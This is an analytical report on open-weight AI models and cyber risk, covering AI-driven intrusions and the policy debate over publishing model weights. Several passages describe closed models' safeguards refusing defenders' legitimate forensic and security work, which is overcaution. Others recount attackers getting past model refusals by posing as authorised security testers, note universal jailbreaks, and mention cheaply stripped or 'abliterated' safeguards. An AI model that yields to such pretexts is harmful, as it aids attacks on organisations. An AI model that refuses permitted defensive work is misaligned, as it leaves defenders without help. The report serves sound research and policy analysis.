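Users can shrink a model through quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. At half a byte (4 bits) per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up 375 gigabytes. The smallest version, at 217 gigabytes, uses about 2.3 bits per parameter. This much rounding can make a model worse, so test results for the one-byte version may not hold for the smallest one.

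Speed is the other obstacle. To write one token, the computer has to read all the active parameters from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / (active parameters × bytes per parameter).

GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, which take up 20 gigabytes at half a byte each. A small desktop machine that reads 250 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most 12.5 tokens a second. Z.ai assumed a speed of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 in its exploit tests. The desktop machine would need at least 18 hours to generate as many tokens as GLM-5.3 would in two hours at that speed.

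Very few PCs can run GLM-5.2, although Red Hot Cyber's *GLM-5.2 Arrives* (2026) has "Runs on Your PC" in its headline. A commenter under Hugging Face's July incident report said that four of NVIDIA's small Spark machines were enough to run the model for analysing an attack. Together they have 512 gigabytes of memory, so a version that stores each parameter in half a byte would fit.

Smaller models are cheaper to run. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn estimates that GLM-5.3 Flash runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and considers the model capable of dangerous hacking. But the exploit results from CAISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI are for the full GLM-5.3, and the smaller Flash version could perform much worse.

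Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is over a year old and covers general ability, not long cyber attacks.

Most people don't need this hardware, because hosting companies run open models for them. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A hosting company can log requests and close accounts, so attackers who use one give up some of the secrecy of running the model themselves.

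### How widely people use open models

There is no complete count of open-model use. The available figures measure different things, and the best-known ones date from late 2025.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

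Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account, is a closer measure of actual use. *State of AI* (2025), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025 and that programming had grown to more than half of all tokens. But OpenRouter's users want to compare models and prices, so they are probably more willing than most people to try an open model. The figures also leave out subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex, which would raise the closed share, and models that people run themselves, which would raise the open share.

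In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 51% of respondents to a question about tools for building agents said they used Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Those who answered are a much narrower group than programmers in general, and someone who tried Ollama once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

Some use doesn't show up in any of the three measures. For example, many of the programmers who used Cursor's Composer 2 probably didn't know at first that it was built on Kimi K2.5.

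### Malware that queried open models in 2025

The first well-documented attack using a named open code model was quite simple. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

The LAMEHUG malware contained task descriptions in plain English. It sent them to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through Hugging Face's hosted service, and the model returned Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. The malware then ran those commands.

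The model probably made little difference to the outcome, because a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware in a few minutes. Generating them each time may have helped the malware get past security software that looks for known commands, but it also made the malware depend on a service that could cut it off. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, said it was the first malware it had seen query a language model in live operations.

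A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running through Ollama, to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and had no known victims. It showed that an open model could do this work without any contact with the model's developer, but it is not evidence of how often criminals use such models.

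### Criminal groups and AI agents in 2026

Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, give a better view of everyday use. The security company KELA found members discussing Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese or uncensored models for coding and technical questions. Some were "abliterated" models, meaning open models whose weights someone has changed to remove refusals. An operator called zeta88 said AI had written most of a control panel in three days, but stressed that someone still had to understand its output and correct it by hand.

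The models seem to have saved the Gentlemen ransomware group time on work it already knew how to do. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* reports that the same chats cover ongoing intrusions, tools for disabling security software, known flaws in Fortinet and Cisco products, and payouts. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* still calls this one of the clearer documented cases of a ransomware crew using language models in its daily work.

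By October some criminals had moved from asking models questions to running agents. The security company SOCRadar found an exposed directory belonging to affiliates of the ransomware groups The Gentlemen and INC. Affiliates use a group's tools to carry out attacks in return for a share of the ransom. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents carried out the intrusions while a person wrote the instructions and approved each step. The directory contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, and the operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

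The attackers mostly got in through known flaws in remote-access software. Once inside, they gained most from reused passwords, one of which opened a victim's VPN, servers and backups. The agents therefore seem to have let a few people attack more victims with methods that already worked. When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security test. The attackers used the models through OpenRouter, which offers both open and closed ones, so this alone doesn't show which kind they used.

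*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign that went further, because the agents found a flaw nobody had reported. Amazon uncovered the campaign and links the attacker to China. On 8 September 2026, the attacker gave a group of agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking a badly secured database server without success. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff pages and research papers and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, which also failed.

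The agents finally got in through an open-source program for analysing medical images. The program had a previously unknown flaw that let an outsider write files anywhere on the server. The agents went from exploring the program's interface to using the flaw in about 11 minutes. The human operator stepped in for only one session, to point them at a second university.

Here the agents probably did change the outcome. A skilled person could have found the same flaw, but few would keep working on one ordinary university server after nearly a day of failure. An agent needs only computing time to keep going, though in Irregular's tests open models were less persistent than closed ones.

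Cairn, the software that directed these agents, is open source, and so is ARTEX, which has appeared in several other campaigns. Both are frameworks, which direct a model's work much as a harness does, and a framework can direct a closed model. News reports sometimes use "open-source AI" without distinguishing the framework from the model. For example, Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but this doesn't establish that the agents used an open-weight model.

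The ARTEX attacks also reached some well-prepared targets. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers warn organisations about security flaws, reported an agent-driven attack through two previously unknown flaws in its help-desk software, Zammad (Muncaster, 2026, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*). *Artex* (Marchive, 2026) later linked the attack to the ARTEX framework. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that between 3 October and 5 November ARTEX agents sent Amazon's decoy servers requests containing the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns.

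Nearly all this evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. Someone leaked The Gentlemen's chats, the ransomware affiliates left a directory open, Cairn's operator ran it on a public server without a password, and the ARTEX agents sent their notes to a decoy. The evidence would therefore miss more careful attackers, who are probably also more skilled.

### Misuse of closed models

The most detailed early account of an AI-run attack involves a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company believes was Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests, much the same trick the ransomware affiliates used a year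 later.

Claude's safeguards therefore didn't prevent the attack, but Anthropic noticed it while it was happening, in September 2025. The company spent about ten days working out the attack's extent, closed the accounts and notified victims. Z.ai could do none of this for a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a private server.

Published cases can't show whether attackers prefer open or closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can search their records for misuse and publish what they find, but misuse of a downloaded model comes to light only through a leak, a mistake or traces on a victim's machine. The LAMEHUG malware was easy to link to Qwen because it contained the model's name and sent its requests to a hosted service. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, investigators might have seen only the commands it generated.

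### After the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and Anthropic warned on 29 September that they significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. Nathan Lambert replied a week later in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

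Events over the next few weeks cast doubt on that view. On 23 October, *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) listed a week's worth of serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and two in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code. People began calling the month "Black October". One GitLab flaw let anyone run programs on the server without logging in, and *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers had used it against Alpine Linux. Moses found an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before its public disclosure, so at least one attacker knew about that flaw before most defenders did.

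In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the earlier post but is "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a period of expensive and difficult repair. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit could take files from a user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the web page that contained it.

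Black October is weak evidence against Lambert's original observation. A burst of disclosures shows that people are finding more flaws, but defenders with closed models are also searching for them. Even an attack on an undisclosed flaw doesn't show which model found it, or whether a model was involved. The Cairn and ARTEX campaigns are stronger evidence that autonomous attacks now happen, but they don't connect those attacks to GLM-5.3.

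The lack of a publicly traced attack is weak evidence too, and a simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose there have been n serious attacks with a particular open model, and each has a probability q of leading to a public report that names it. If the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no such report is

(1 − q)^n.

Nobody knows q, but investigations so far suggest it is low. If q is 5%, ten attacks would leave no public trace about 60% of the time, and fifty would leave none about 8% of the time. The lack of public traces is therefore compatible with a handful of serious attacks but is evidence against a large wave. A large wave should also show up as unusual damage, whichever model was used, and Lambert's point about the first month rests partly on the absence of such damage.

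Five weeks was also a short time, since investigators can take months to discover an intrusion and longer to describe it, and spies try to stay hidden for years. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested Meta's models for cyber ability, expects governments to train models such as GLM and Kimi further for attack, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. A government would have good reason to keep such a model secret. Yet Saxe also thinks that AI has so far favoured defenders. But in June the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was speeding up attacks and making them larger and more sophisticated (discussed in Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

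### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented defensive use of an open code model took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the company that distributes most of these models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from beginning to end.

The agents got in with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and this one exploited two weaknesses in that system to run its own code on a processing machine. From there the agents took control of the underlying server, collected passwords and access keys, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or the software it publishes.

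Hugging Face caught the intrusion partly with AI. A language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security alerts, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. The team then had to read a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to work out what the agents had done.

The team first tried closed models through their commercial interfaces. Analysing the log meant submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

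The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Agents based on the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the sequence of events, listed which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

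Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack, but it was contained by familiar measures such as closing the two weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The analysis helped with replacing credentials by showing which ones were at risk.

Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it and thought it might be an unrestricted open-weight one, but the attack came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI traces the incident to its internal cybersecurity work in July and says the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page report of late July with OpenAI's much shorter account at the time.

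skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts Hugging Face's longer timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents averaged nearly three actions a minute, so a person could hardly have read the record as fast as they produced it. The activity lasted four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

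A closed model carried out the attack, safeguards on other closed models hindered the investigation, and investigators used an open model from a Chinese company for the forensic work. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident, but it doesn't treat the episode as an argument against safeguards.

The advice is sensible, though Hugging Face's business depends on open models and the evidence is a single incident. The company did not report comparing GLM-5.2's analysis with another model's, so the time saved is its own estimate. An outside test supports the choice of model. Axios reported in June that the security company Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents.

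A closed developer could remove the first obstacle by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company would need approval before an attack, and it would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outside provider. A company with the hardware to run an open model itself avoids both problems. One commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether smaller organisations could get useful results from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hugging Face used a model nearly thirty times that size, so its experience doesn't show whether they could.

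### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use open models to look for flaws in their own software before an attack. On 14 August, the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a site for disclosing vulnerabilities. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity.

For comparison, Fasano and colleagues say the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two totals don't show which model is better at finding flaws, because they depend on how many people searched, for how long and in which programs. Both totals also come from companies that have an interest in promoting their own models.

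A count of reported flaws is a poor measure of improved security, because someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Many reports can fail at the first step alone, as they did in CyberGym's search for new flaws. Z.ai's figure would be much more informative if it came with the number of flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed.

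Open models can let people do this work even if they can't get vetted access to a restricted closed model. The networking company Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web. An organisation can run such a model on secret code without sending the code anywhere, and a volunteer who maintains a small project can use one without anyone's approval.

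jyn thinks that the hardest part will be getting the fixes installed. As Epoch AI's Firefox test showed, a defender who publishes a fix may help attackers for as long as users take to update.

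## Arguments about what open release does for attackers and defenders

How long users take to install fixes matters in nearly every argument over whether developers should publish the weights of models that can hack. Anthropic and AISI worry that attackers will get such models before defenders have repaired their software. Z.ai, Hugging Face and Nathan Lambert are more concerned about defenders who would otherwise have no capable model. Several of these parties have money at stake.

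### The preparation window

Closed models have so far reached each new level of cyber skill first, and AISI regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on this idea in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software and did not release the model to the public. For this to work, the organisations have to find the flaws that attackers would find later, write fixes and get users to install them before open models catch up.

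Defenders had a tight schedule. Glasswing began on 7 April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the window for exploit writing lasted a little under five months. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding that appears as a headline beside Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If those three months are mostly the time organisations take to install a fix, defenders had about five weeks to find and confirm the flaws.

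Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the time well. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of those bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 of them in a single release and rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code. Before it got Mythos Preview, Mozilla had built its system for finding and sorting bugs using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the preparation didn't depend on restricted access. There was still a delay between publishing a fix and users receiving it, which GLM-5.3 exploited in Epoch AI's October test.

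Open-source projects had a harder time, because many rely on volunteers. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about six weeks, and Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws in those projects. The maintainers had patched 75, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws with a published fix, a count that includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. The success rate also depends on whether the total includes flaws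 that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone:

| Count of fixes | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 with a published fix | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The first column of percentages is a fairer measure of the whole programme than of maintainers' work, which the second column measures better. About 87% of the findings hadn't reached anyone who could fix them, mainly because people have to check them first. Poireault quotes Anthropic as saying it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

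The dashboard figure rose by 208 between early September and November, from the 421 that Garrity reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck also counted only 15 new fixes in that period, which on its own would make repair look as if it had almost stopped. VulnCheck has an interest in a striking result because it sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has one because Glasswing promotes its best model.

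Some reports need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

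The ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source work, not the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much larger figure for partners, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but this is a count of discoveries rather than repairs. Some evidence suggests that companies repair their own code faster than volunteers do. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a model that anyone could buy.

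Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Garrity had warned in September that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. If that explains the duplicates, an attacker with a comparable model could find those flaws too. The window therefore seems to have helped organisations with their own engineers and automatic updates, but left many volunteer projects with known flaws when GLM-5.3 arrived.

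### Irreversibility

The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, because anyone can copy the model and run it where the developer can't see it. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the released model.

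How much open release helps attackers depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The default safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and without safeguards the model completed 34. This is Anthropic's own result, and it doesn't show what a patient attacker could achieve by disguising the requests. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can still fix those models. Stripping the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

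Permanence has benefits too. A hospital or research group that builds on an open model knows that the developer can't change or discontinue it, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Permanence makes mistakes more serious, since the developer can't act on anything it learns later, but a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have does no extra harm by staying available.

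Lambert argues in the Interconnects commentary on GLM-5.3 that if Z.ai hadn't released such a model, another developer would have. If so, the least careful developer determines when everyone gets the capability. This limits what one company can achieve by holding back, but even a few months' delay would have given maintainers time to work through more of the ledger.

### Equal access for defenders

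Closed models' safeguards can also stop people from protecting their own systems. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July after closed models refused to analyse its attack log. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the writer's security requests, and that Fable's safeguards flagged a scan of the team's own software.

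Anthropic's answer is to vet defenders, and in October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, reverse-engineering malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is open to a small number of organisations. On the 50 CyScenarioBench tasks, the safeguards blocked 46 at the Defense level and none at the Red Team level. These tasks are attacks, so the result doesn't show that Defense Access gets in the way of defensive work. A more useful test would be whether a model at that level would read the log that Hugging Face's investigators couldn't get Claude to analyse.

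Vetted access can't help an organisation that fails to qualify or isn't allowed to send its code to an outside company. Volunteers who maintain public projects now have more help than before, because Anthropic and Z.ai both offer to scan open-source code on request. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for secret code and confidential data.

It also supports releasing a good general coding model more than releasing the best available exploit writer. Hugging Face did its analysis with GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as much as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. But defenders can use exploits too. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning project, advises maintainers to treat a report without a reproducible demonstration as only a candidate vulnerability. A model that can build the demonstration would spare maintainers some of the checking that now slows them down. Fasano and colleagues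 at Anthropic criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards but accept that its abilities can help defenders.

Hugging Face hosts open models and Z.ai sells access to its own, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a matter of fairness, arguing that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Closed developers gain if customers or governments come to see open models as dangerous. *When guardrails go wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, accuses them of lobbying to hamper their open competitors. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, repeats a single anonymous source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models.

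### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If the model were not released, attackers would still have closed models, older open models, conventional hacking tools and their own skill.

Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, argued soon after the Mythos announcement that the backlash against open models drew one broad policy from many unknowns, and that this policy might itself weaken security. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. The security company Aisle claims that its agents beat Mythos in several tests.

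This is a good reply about finding flaws, where open models were already close to closed ones, but a weaker one about building exploits. GLM-5.3 wrote cheap, working browser exploits only weeks after Kimi K3 failed to complete any on ExploitBench. An intelligence service that employs exploit writers gains mostly speed from this, while a small criminal group may become able to build exploits it couldn't build before.

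In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that the main danger is agents running privately. Most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, Saxe argues, but these agents could help them with many tasks at once. One person could direct a team of agents through every stage of a break-in. The ransomware affiliates whose files SOCRadar found in October worked in much this way, but they used OpenRouter, so attackers don't always need a private copy of a model.

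The House committee also cites a case in which an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a model from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer. This is better evidence of harm than most published cases offer, but to measure the marginal risk, we would need to know whether the tool would have worked with a closed model or an older open one.

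Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also be misleading. Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in July, and GLM-5.3 improved on Kimi K3's in August. Each developer could call its own contribution modest compared with the previous model, but the best open score more than doubled over the summer.

### Whether attackers adapt faster than organisations patch

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. According to The Next Web, he replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

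They may have different systems in mind. A Firefox fix reaches most users automatically, while a hospital may have to test an update against its medical equipment before installing it. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and an organisation takes 90 days to install the fix, the organisation is exposed for 60 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 89 days, and the organisation would have to install the fix within 61 days to return to 60 days of exposure.

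*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that faster exploitation would lead to more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. The affiliates in October mostly got in that way, although ransomware groups had been doing so for years. VulnCheck, however, credits Anthropic with discovering 442 vulnerabilities in the public catalogue and has found real attacks using only two of them. Perhaps the fixes arrived in time or most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, but some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

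Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Anthropic recommends some of the same measures, including safer default settings, detailed logs and a second proof of identity at login, because they work even when a patch is late. A second login step would probably have hindered the October affiliates, who gained most of their access inside victims' networks through reused passwords. Delaying attackers' access to dangerous models can still help, because hardening a network takes time too. Lambert is somewhat reassured by reports that incident responders were overworked during Black October, because they suggest that people were at least trying to patch everything.

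### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai used its two-week delay to let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it widened access and published the weights. On its own service, it also screens requests and monitors the model's reasoning for signs of misuse.

Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn a few partners, but maintainers need that long on average to patch one serious bug, and users must then install the fix. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while using the companies' most capable security models. Lambert credits Z.ai with doing some of the right things but thinks safeguards on its own service barely matter once the weights are released.

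Z.ai has financial reasons to keep any delay in releasing weights short. By late June, its Hong Kong shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, according to KrASIA, helped by GLM-5.2's reputation for approaching the leading American models. A long delay would make Z.ai less distinct from its closed competitors. But its decision in November to hold back GLM-5.4's weights suggests it now regards some delay as normal for a model with strong cyber skills.

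### Keeping dangerous skills out of the weights

A developer could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text far better than models protected by post-training alone. They could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

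This method will probably work less well for hacking. Much of what an exploit writer needs is ordinary programming skill, such as tracing how a program uses memory, and a developer can't filter that out of a code model. It may be more practical to leave security tasks out of reinforcement learning. Kimi K3's weak exploit scores suggest that coding and exploitation can be separated to some degree. But anyone with the weights, suitable training tasks and enough computing power could add the skill later. Leaving these tasks out would also give defenders a weaker tool to start with.

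AISI has published a list of open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, along with possible methods in training, safeguards, auditing and access. AISI thinks no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The House chairs' report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. It is mainly about American dependence on these models and covers cyber attacks as one of several risks.

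In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairs found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models. They also found that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance, and they describe the worry that companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying American models, a stronger claim than the published experiments on distillation support. They also conclude that China spreads open models deliberately to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

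Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairs compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the chairs themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba any data. Their argument that models are hard to trace is stronger. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a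 product without telling customers, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations of the report's 12. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have the government evaluate them systematically.

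Most of these measures would do little to stop attackers. Criminals can download GLM-5.3 regardless of what federal contractors are allowed to use, and they could get an equally capable American open model just as easily. The chairs' separate proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences are more relevant to that problem. The chairs also warn against assuming that Chinese models are still six months behind in cyber security. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag supports that warning, but Epoch AI's longer estimate does not.

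### Government policy on open models

American policy has so far dealt mainly with closed models. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but as of August it didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December 2026. No Chinese company joined, so the agreement doesn't bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, even if it covers the American companies' open models.

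Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Meanwhile, a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

China's government has an industrial reason to support open release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes how low prices and public weights spread Chinese models, and how wide use then helps to improve them. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" of AI, but Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic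 cyber misuse.

China may not support open release indefinitely. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would do more than any measure the US has adopted to slow the spread of new open models that can hack. It would also deprive foreign defenders of new versions of the models that Hugging Face now advises them to keep ready.
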